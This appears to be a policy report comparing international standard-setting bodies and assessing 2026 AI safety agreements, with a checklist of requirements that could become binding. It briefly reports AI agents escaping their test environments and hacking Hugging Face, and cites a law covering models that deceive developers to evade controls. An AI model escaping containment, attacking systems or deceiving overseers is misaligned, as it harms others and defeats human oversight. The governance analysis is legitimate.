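The effect of outside checks seems to depend on their consequences. ICAO's audits matter to airlines partly because governments with large markets may act on the same weaknesses. The WHO's external evaluations are voluntary, and no country loses market access over a low score.

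The cases suggest that governments follow a rule when officials can test compliance and when breaking the rule would lose a government more than it gains, either because its equipment would no longer work with everyone else's or because others would deny it access. Some behaviour doesn't fit this pattern. South Africa promptly reported a new COVID-19 variant and suffered for it, and 32 countries wrote most of the breast-milk code into law although they faced no penalty for ignoring it. Professional habit and domestic campaigners probably explain part of this.

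### Whether declarations hardened

None of the declarations of principles from these five bodies became a technical standard. The talks on cloning ended in a second declaration, and nobody is responsible for writing the measurable standards that UNESCO's recommendation on AI calls for. Doping comes closest to being an exception, but the testable rules came from WADA, and governments had already decided to negotiate a convention when they signed their declaration.

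The texts that gained legal force were technical from the start and did not have to become more exact to gain it. The 1944 treaty gave legal force to ICAO's standards, an article of the radio treaty gave it to the ITU's recommendation on ship identity numbers, and the WTO agreements gave it to Codex limits.

A body whose standards bind through another organization's rules must meet that organization's conditions. Mexico once challenged American rules on "dolphin-safe" labels for tuna and relied on the standards of a regional dolphin conservation agreement. *International Food Standards and WTO Law* (Maidana-Eletti, 2014) explains that the WTO's Appellate Body refused in 2012 to treat these as international standards because new members could join the agreement only by invitation, and the existing members had to approve each invitation by consensus. Under the TBT Agreement, a standard-setting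 body must be open to all WTO members at every stage of its work. WTO panels would therefore not hold other countries to a product standard written by a small, closed group of advanced countries, even if it were precise and sensible.

### Ships, banks and reactors

Three other bodies provide a check on these findings. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) helps show the effect of tacit acceptance because it uses it for some treaty amendments and not others. Most technical changes to its ship safety treaty take effect within two years unless enough countries object, but changes to its founding convention need explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the members. In November 1991 the IMO adopted an amendment that gave its Facilitation Committee, which works on simplifying port formalities, a permanent place in that convention. The amendment came into force in December 2008, according to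 *Amendments to the IMO Convention* on i-law, a maritime law database. A 1993 amendment took nine years. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists a December 2021 amendment as not yet in force.

The old procedure also delayed rules that directly affected pollution. In October 1971, governments adopted amendments on tankers' cargo tanks to the 1954 treaty on oil pollution at sea, but i-law's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments* shows that they never came into force. Tacit acceptance solved the delay, but compliance at sea depends on port inspectors who can detain a ship. This matches the pattern in aviation.

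The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose members are central banks and bank regulators, is a harder test because its decisions "do not have legal force", according to its *Charter*. It makes them by consensus. Its standards include minimum levels of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Members promise to write the standards into domestic law by a set date and to undergo reviews by their peers. In October 2025 the Basel Committee (2025) reported that its revised standards on credit and operational risk were in effect in around 80 per cent of its 27 member jurisdictions. In December 2025 a review gave the United Kingdom only the second-highest grade, "largely compliant", for its rules on stable funding and large exposures (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant*, 2025).

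Capital rules are partly a cooperation problem, since a country with laxer rules gives its own banks an advantage over foreign ones. Some of the pressure to comply comes from banks' need for access to foreign markets. Since 1991, American law has generally barred the Federal Reserve from admitting a foreign bank's branch unless it is satisfied that the home country supervises the whole bank. Some Basel texts have also become law through another body, as food standards did. *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021) describes how guidance on supervisory colleges, in which regulators from several countries jointly oversee one bank, became binding in the EU.

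The United States, which has the largest financial market, has been among the slowest countries to finish applying the Basel Committee's 2017 revisions to its capital rules. American regulators issued a new proposal for applying them only on 19 March 2026, after nearly three years of controversy, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame, Take Two* (2026). On 1 December Michelle Bowman, who heads bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that the final vote should come by the end of the year (Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*). Other countries have had to wait, and none could credibly shut out American banks in the meantime. The EU was in a similar position over beef.

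The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has both voluntary and binding rules. Its safety standards for reactors and radiation bind the agency's own operations and the projects it assists. They are otherwise voluntary for states, though many national regulators base their own rules on them. Its inspections are binding under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material into bombs. The treaty also bars its members from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA inspections apply. The safety standards have no such access condition.

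Both sets of rules are testable, since a radiation dose limit is at least as exact as an inventory of uranium, but governments have different incentives to break them. A badly run reactor endangers its own country most, so the government already has some reason to keep it safe, although the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986 crossed many borders. A government that secretly builds a bomb benefits while endangering its neighbours. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives a similar reason for independent inspection in disarmament treaties, where every state has an interest in how each of the others behaves.

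Those inspections also suited the states that already had the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology as an attempt to lock in American dominance. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop others from getting weapons. Even then, access conditions had limits. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India never joined, and in 2008 the exporting countries exempted it from their restrictions.

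### Promising only what one would do anyway

A good compliance record may mean only that a rule required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued this in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, against scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that enforcement contributes little to this. The Chayeses blamed most breaches on unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or social and economic change beyond governments' control, and recommended help and openness over punishment.

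We can learn little from counting breaches of a treaty unless we also know how difficult the treaty was to comply with. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, just as governments may choose treaties that are easy to comply with.

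Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by depth, or how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits do. Suppose a state gains by cheating for one year, and the others then stop complying for some number of years. A loss next year counts for 95 per cent of the same loss this year, the rate Downs and colleagues use. To deter cheating, the state must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained. The amounts in the table are invented.

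| Agreement | Gain from one year's cheating | Yearly loss under punishment | Years of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deeper | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Deepest | 60 | 3 | No number is enough |

In the middle row, the loss from three years of punishment is 2 × (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86), or about 5.4, which is less than the gain of 6. A fourth year raises the loss to about 7. Even endless punishment adds up to only 19 times the yearly loss, which is 57 in the last row. Downs and colleagues work through a more realistic case, in which two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment can sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but no punishment, however long, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

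Downs and colleagues then look for deep treaties without enforcement and find few. The first agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit nuclear missiles froze land-based launchers when the Americans were building none. The second allowed each side's total number of weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, often cited as a model of a successful treaty. As commitments deepened in trade and European integration, governments also strengthened enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede some exceptions, including the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe, though they doubt that agreements made as the Soviet system was collapsing are a fair test.

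This objection applies to several rows of the comparison table. Members have never used their power to veto an ICAO standard, perhaps in part because a state that dislikes one can notify ICAO that its own practice differs. Estonia can report that it follows the recommendation on AI because EU law already requires most of the measures involved. Codex supports Downs and colleagues most clearly. Once governments could lose something because of Codex standards, disputed ones could wait years for adoption.

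The objection is weaker where a rule changed what somebody did. Pilots had to pass an English test, Kyrgyzstan suspended five airlines, and the EU let Peru sell its fish as sardines. Each time, access to foreign airspace or markets was at stake, as Downs and colleagues would predict. The missing reports on travel restrictions also support Downs and colleagues against the Chayeses, since neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity can explain why the reports are missing.

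Their model also helps explain why the tariffs the WTO authorized did not end the hormone ban. In the model, a punishment works if it outweighs the offender's gain, whether or not it matches the harm to others. WTO arbitrators instead match the punishment to the harm. They set the American tariffs to equal the exporters' lost sales, whatever the ban was worth to European governments.

### A small and chosen sample

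With ten rows and seven possible explanations, more than one account could fit the table. The rows are also not independent, since the same governments sit in every body and often send people from the same ministries. The five bodies are well known because they have lasted, and the IMO, the Basel Committee and the IAEA have lasted too. The table omits organisations that failed early or that governments planned but never created, so it may make building a working regime look easier than it is.

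Even a small sample can refute a general claim, such as that legal force guarantees compliance. The evidence is weaker for the positive finding that governments tend to follow testable rules when departing from them has real consequences. Somebody had to judge how strong each access condition was, and knowing whether governments complied could have influenced that judgment.

### What studies of treaties find

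A larger body of evidence comes from research on treaties in general. In 2022 Hoffman and colleagues published a review in *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. Of these, 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and they covered 53 treaties, as the co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

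*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only treaties on trade and finance had measurable effects in the intended direction. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security did not. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature tested that was associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as fines or expulsion that a court, committee or other authority can impose. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is consistent with the comparison table, in which outside checking has limited value when it has no consequences.

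Trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement clauses. This is consistent with access conditions mattering, because a trade treaty is itself an exchange of access. Each country lowers its tariffs because the others lower theirs, and it can raise them again if they cheat. Human rights treaties have no such exchange, because a government that mistreats its own citizens takes nothing from other governments that they could withhold in return.

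The review also reports some harmful effects. Countries in the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit while expecting few consequences. It is also possible that troubled countries joined under pressure and then got worse for other reasons. Statistics on who signed cannot fully separate these explanations.

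The review has other limits as a guide to technical standards. It converts all results to Z-statistics, which measure how far a finding stands out from chance, so a large study of a tiny effect can score higher than a small study of a big one. It covers only 53 of more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study the famous ones. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may lack good studies. Their shipping category covers many agreements, so the lack of a measurable effect there does not show that port inspections fail.

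They also found larger effects when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. They suggest that the attention and contact among officials during negotiations may do more than the later legal steps. This is a point in favour of declarations, which also bring officials together. A simpler reading is that governments change their policies shortly before they sign, as Downs and colleagues would expect, and the treaty records a decision already made.

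Treaties from smaller negotiating forums did better, and those from UN agencies had no measurable effect. In consensus talks, each additional government can ask for a weaker clause. In August 2025, negotiations on a UN plastics treaty collapsed for the second time without agreement on the basics. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* (2025) reports that Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater see a wider pattern of many meetings and little effect. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes the trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, kept its legal duties few so that the American president could join without Senate approval.

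ICAO and the anti-doping convention have partly escaped the trade-off between broad membership and exact rules, since each covers nearly every state and still has exact rules. A small group writes the rules, ICAO's Council of 36 in one case and WADA in the other, and all the members apply them unless they object. Governments accept this because a country that stayed outside could lose air routes or the chance to host the Olympics. The Basel Committee's standards work without legal force partly because it has only 27 member jurisdictions, all with banks that want to operate in one another's markets.

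## AI safety agreements and proposals in 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The UN's scientific panel on AI described the incident in September, as world leaders met in New York. AI came up in 128 of the 194 national speeches there, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Governments have responded together mainly with declarations, while the rules that carry penalties come from national or European law.

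### The texts now in place

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership. The General Assembly set it up in August 2025, along with the scientific panel, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, while *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) puts the number at 170. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the work on safety with Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. They want the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including UNESCO's recommendation, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024 and the technical standards that engineers already use.

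The dialogue cannot make rules. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that members can next review its role in 2027 or 2028. A baseline made of voluntary texts would also be voluntary, though a ministry with few specialists might find a single list useful to copy.

Finland and Norway led *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Leaders from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and Türkiye, had signed by 21 September, as had the president of the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France had not. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the text as a call for binding international oversight, but the wording is weaker.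 It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and verify compliance. It uses the word "mandatory" for "pre-deployment testing", but in a list of things that companies should do.

The Paris Declaration is more detailed. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the version on the Dutch government's website, lists nine governments and nine companies that signed on 9 November:

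- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** four based in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face), four in Europe (Mistral AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs) and Canada's Cohere.

The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese company. The signatories commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. Several other commitments are heavily qualified. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incident reporting the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The most definite promise, which an inspector could check by asking a company for a demonstration, is that developers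 will build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone further in legal form by opening a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications to take effect. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI, but they can choose how to deal with private companies and may exempt national security. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists the convention among the efforts that many researchers consider insufficient.

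The EU's AI Act of 2024 is law in all 27 member states and covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there, including American and Chinese ones. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

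The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards that two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have to write. A company that follows these standards will be legally presumed to comply, much as a government that follows Codex is at the WTO. The two bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline. That November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the standards were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models can meanwhile follow a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. In aviation, governments drafted the technical annexes before giving them legal force, whereas the EU passed its law first, and its inspectors still lack some of the standards they are supposed to check against.

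The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary standards for most industries, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities and audit itself. Private auditors certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Auditors can check whether a company has assessed its risks, but the standard sets no limit on the capabilities of the company's models.

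The table classifies these texts by obligation, precision and delegation, the three properties that Abbott and colleagues distinguish. The last column shows whether companies or states would lose much by ignoring each text.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Binding in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva dialogue | None | Low | None | No |
| Call for Control | None | Low | None yet | No |
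| Paris Declaration | None | Low, except on shutdown | National authorities, as each sees fit | Too early to tell |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify | Low | A conference of the parties, without penalties | Unlikely for developers |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for companies on the EU market | Mixed, with standards unfinished | The Commission and the courts | Yes, for most large developers |
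| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Fairly high on procedures, none on models | Private auditors | Only where customers ask for it |

### What governments and companies want

The United States opposes new global bodies for AI. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued on economic grounds that governments should treat AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, and that a country's sovereignty depends on whether it can contribute to the next breakthroughs (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

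The American objection to global AI rules is a serious one. If AI speeds up medicine and economic growth, slowing it would delay those benefits. American companies would also carry much of the burden of any global rule, while other countries would hold most of the votes on it. The United States does not refuse every kind of agreement, and seems to object mainly to outside authority. In September, President Trump hosted technology executives who accepted a voluntary safety code, and the Center on International Cooperation mentions a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

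China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported shared global governance at the same meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Fu also warned against "digital hegemony" and blocs that force countries to take sides. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, by Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China, sets out such a UN-centred system. It also records China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chinese authorities released the third version of their domestic AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, according to Zhang's *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend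 UN Security Council meeting* (2026).

None of these statements commits China to letting foreign inspectors examine its developers' models, so nobody has yet tested how far its support goes. Other Security Council members also disagreed about who should decide. France wanted states to write common rules and build a global mechanism within the UN, while Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

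Two leading American developers asked the Council for common testing standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted shared standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning each other of new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what frontier models can do.

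The companies have an obvious reason to want a common standard, because a developer that spends months on safety tests falls behind one that skips them. This is a cooperation problem, and a common standard would put the same burden on both. It might also suit large developers because small rivals would find compliance harder to afford. Oweke complained to Stokel-Walker that the companies call for governments to band together but have "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses AI. The industry is also divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta want development to continue at full speed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

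Testing standards would also be hard to write. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score, and that nobody can foresee every way a model might cause harm. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, said its tests could not certify a system as safe.

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the largest economies, in 2027, and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: AI that does what people want and that they can stop, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The government intends to seek this agreement before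 introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The four aims are principles that an inspector could not test as they stand. The same announcement also describes a testable rule, in a British cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours or face fines. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, which makes it a better forum than Paris for reaching the states that matter. But it works by consensus and its statements have no legal force, so any duty would have to come from national laws or another body. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

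On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told a conference in Barbados that governments should develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. A testing regime could produce technical standards, but a framework built on principles would start as a declaration. None of the five bodies compared earlier turned such a declaration into a technical standard. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so meeting the deadline will be up to a successor, whom members had not yet chosen.

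### A framework convention with annexes

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 26 September that states should consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention is a treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's 1992 climate convention did, and leaves detailed rules for later. Balakrishnan did not suggest how the rules should change, but governments could add technical annexes and amend them by tacit acceptance, so that a new limit would bind every government that did not object in time.

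AI rules would need some procedure of this kind because they go out of date quickly. Most proposals apply to models whose training exceeds a certain amount of computation. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), OpenAI used about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely hold a conversation, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4. The lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, and the highest would only just have covered GPT-4. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation for the same ability, so some researchers want to revise the thresholds every couple of months.

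Existing procedures are slower than that. Even the World Anti-Doping Agency's list of drugs banned in sport takes about 90 days to change, and most treaty amendments take a year or more. An AI annex would have to be updated at least as quickly as that list, and governments would need to trust its drafters as much as they trust the agency.

Balakrishnan cited the ITU and the IAEA as models for a body that sets common technical standards, but most of their technical standards are voluntary. The binding parts are the radio treaty and the nuclear inspections, which depend on states wanting a place in the frequency register and access to nuclear material. An AI body could borrow tacit acceptance, under which rules bind states that don't object, from ICAO and the WHO. This procedure kept their rules current and applied them to nearly every state, but the Health Regulations show that it does little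 for compliance when other states have nothing to withhold. Copying only ICAO's annexes and tacit acceptance would leave out other states' ability to withhold benefits, which made aviation standards work.

A convention would also need to include the governments that host the developers. The United States has rejected the idea, and its record on climate is a discouraging precedent, since it signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. A treaty among the other states would mostly regulate companies outside their territory. An opt-out would let a reluctant government join and reject the annexes it dislikes, but that government would probably keep only the commitments it found easy, as Downs and colleagues would expect.

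### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes an access condition. States would create an International AI Organization to certify countries, leaving the licensing of companies to each national regulator. The scheme would work in five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country has adopted the standards in law and can enforce them.
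3. It certifies the countries that pass.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified ones, and may stop selling them specialised chips.
5. A country must have these trade restrictions in its own law to be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of enforcement. Punishing an offender is expensive and damages goodwill, so each government hopes that another will do it. Here, a government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that national regulators license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Poorer countries could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them.

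The proposal copies ICAO's audits of national regulators and the American and European practice of restricting airlines from countries that fail. It also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. These are the right parts to copy. ICAO's standards have the most effect where foreign governments can refuse an aircraft or a pilot, and the task force's lists matter because they make foreign banks wary of the listed countries.

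The comparison with aviation fails on enforcement. The United States was among the enforcers in aviation, and the countries under pressure were mostly smaller. In AI, the United States hosts the strongest public models and rejects new global bodies, so the certified countries might have to shut out American products that their own companies use every day. The EU kept out American beef for decades, but its consumers could buy other beef. Trager and colleagues concede that if even a small number of key markets left, others might follow. Customs officers would also struggle to detect the use of AI in imports. An aircraft displays its registration, but a carmaker may not disclose that an AI model helped write its software.

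Secrecy is another obstacle. The nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping others from getting the bomb, but the leading AI states are competing with each other and would worry that inspectors might pass on their companies' methods. Trager and colleagues therefore leave contact with companies to national regulators wherever possible.

Belfield proposes controlling chips, which avoids the border problem. An International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA would monitor national regulators, and a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would allow only compliant countries to import the most advanced chips. Governments would begin with a registry that gives each chip a unique number, then add random audits and later security features on the chips. The chips are physical objects, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only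 one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for the goods controlled by nuclear exporters.

Belfield's scheme borrows the most important feature of the nuclear regime, which tied supply to inspection. It depends on the United States even more than the nuclear regime did, and the United States already restricts chip sales to China for strategic reasons. China would find it hard to distinguish an added safety condition from containment. The Soviet Union saw the 1946 American plan for nuclear control in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues already criticise export controls as zero-sum thinking that leaves less room for cooperation. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme makes much less sense if developers learn to build frontier models with far less computation, or spread the work over many small sites.

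### Trade rules that favour international standards

Governments could give AI standards some force without a new treaty, because WTO rules already favour product regulations that follow international standards. If ISO and the IEC published a standard for testing AI in medical devices, for example, a country that demanded different tests might have to justify them. Stokel-Walker reports that Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU, has argued that standards can turn broad AI safety commitments into practical requirements.

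ISO's standards would probably qualify as international standards under WTO rules because national standards bodies from all over the world can take part. A standard written by the nine governments that signed in Paris probably would not, since the WTO's judges have refused to recognise standards from bodies that are not open to every WTO member. A conflict is already possible because European standards bodies have been drafting their own quality management standard for the AI Act, and an exporter with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could ask why that isn't enough.

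This route would put pressure on the wrong governments because, as with Codex, a country with stricter rules than the standard risks a complaint, while a country with no rules does not. The United States could use an ISO standard to challenge the AI Act without adopting any requirements at home. Exporting companies might still meet the standard to sell abroad, but only if foreign governments required it.

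Much of the trade in AI would also fall outside the WTO's rules on goods. When a company in Brazil sends questions to a model running in Virginia, it is buying a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has weaker provisions on international standards. Since the WTO's appeals court has had no judges for years, a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing it.

Neither ICAO nor the IAEA is a precedent for this route. The closest precedent is the ITU's incorporation by reference. It worked for ships' radio numbers because the treaty named one edition of one document and governments already wanted a single numbering system. No trade agreement names an AI standard the way the WTO agreement on food safety names Codex.

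### A few regulators first

A small group of regulators could agree on tests and reporting rules, recognise each other's results and invite others to join later. Trager and colleagues recommend starting this way alongside wider talks, because a small agreement that works might push the remaining states towards a broad one. The Paris Declaration has a similar aim, as its signatories want to use an existing international network of AI testing bodies to make results easier to compare. Britain has also offered other governments the help of its AI Security Institute.

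Mutual recognition would benefit companies if passing one set of tests let them sell in several countries. Pilot licences work this way under ICAO's rules, and this is one of the best features of that system to copy. But airlines need permission to land in another country, while hardly any of the Paris signatories outside the EU require frontier models to pass a test before entering their markets. A shared certificate would therefore not yet give companies access to more markets.

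Small groups have succeeded when they included whoever controlled what others needed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, began in the mid-1970s with seven governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, and has grown to 48. The Basel Committee's members include every major financial centre. The Paris group includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or the governments that could compel these companies.

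The EU may be the nearest thing to a small group with leverage. Trager and colleagues note that its 2016 data protection law influenced rules or company policies in at least 120 countries, because firms such as Apple and Google wanted to keep their European customers. Google signed nothing in Paris, but it has to obey the AI Act to offer its models in Europe. If Britain, Japan and Canada adopted the same tests, a developer would find it difficult to refuse the tests because it would lose a much larger market, though the American government might retaliate on its behalf.

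Countries that joined later would have to accept rules that others had written, and China has already objected to cliques in technology. African and Asian governments might object too, although Kenya, South Africa and Singapore signed the September call and Sierra Leone signed in Paris. The founders could reserve seats for African and Asian governments from the start, as ICAO does for each major region on its Council. Talks would then be slower and the rules perhaps weaker, as is usual in larger negotiations.

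## Which AI safety requirements could become binding international standards

Governments can ask six questions about a proposed AI safety requirement before they spend years negotiating it. Each is based on something that helped or hindered the older international bodies.

1. Can an outsider test it? Governments clearly changed their conduct only for rules that an inspector, a laboratory or a customer could check.
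2. Does a state gain when others adopt it? If it would gain even more by cheating, the rule also needs enforcement.
3. Can others withhold something valuable from those who fail, such as a market or advanced chips?
4. Does a national authority exist to apply it? Many health ministries accepted duties that they had no staff or laboratories to carry out.
5. Does checking expose secrets? An aircraft inspector learns little that a rival airline could use, but someone who tests an unreleased AI model may learn a great deal.
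6. Will the technical content last longer than the time needed to agree on it? ICAO takes about two years just to draft a standard.

A requirement that nobody can test is unlikely to work, whatever the answers to the other questions. How much the other weaknesses matter depends on the case. Countries, for example, follow a common telephone numbering plan without any threat of punishment. The table applies these questions to eight requirements under discussion in 2026. "Feasible soon" means that governments could agree on a binding text within about two years, using existing methods.

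| Requirement | Testable by outsiders | Gain when others adopt it | Access to withhold | National authority | Secrets at risk | Outlasts the talks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common terms and incident categories | Yes | Yes, with little reason to cheat | Not needed | Yes | None | Mostly | Feasible soon |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Yes, once the event is known | Yes, but silence can pay | Markets, weakly | EU, China, some US states | Some | Yes | Feasible under conditions |
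| Shared test methods and report formats | Formats yes, results less so | Yes, with little reason to cheat | Not needed | Yes | Few | Formats yes, methods no | Feasible soon |
| Independent testing before release, with mutual recognition | Partly | Yes, but testing costs time | Markets that require a test | A few | Many | Only with frequent updates | Feasible under conditions |
| Security of model weights | Partly | Yes, but spying pays | Little | Few | Most of all | Partly | Unlikely now |
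| Reporting of very large training runs | Yes, on rented computers | Yes, but hiding a run pays | Advanced chips | Few | Some | No | Feasible under conditions |
| Working shutdown mechanism | Yes, by demonstration | Yes, at low cost | Markets | Few | Few | Yes | Feasible under conditions |
| Capability thresholds that trigger a halt | Not reliably | Yes, but cheating pays most | Advanced chips | None | Many | No | Unlikely now |

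### Terms, formats and deadlines

Lawmakers do not yet agree on what an AI incident is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds an important difference over whether harm must already have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near misses, but the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, does not. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" means a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, mostly covers events that have killed or injured people. However, even if no harm has occurred, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe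 and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

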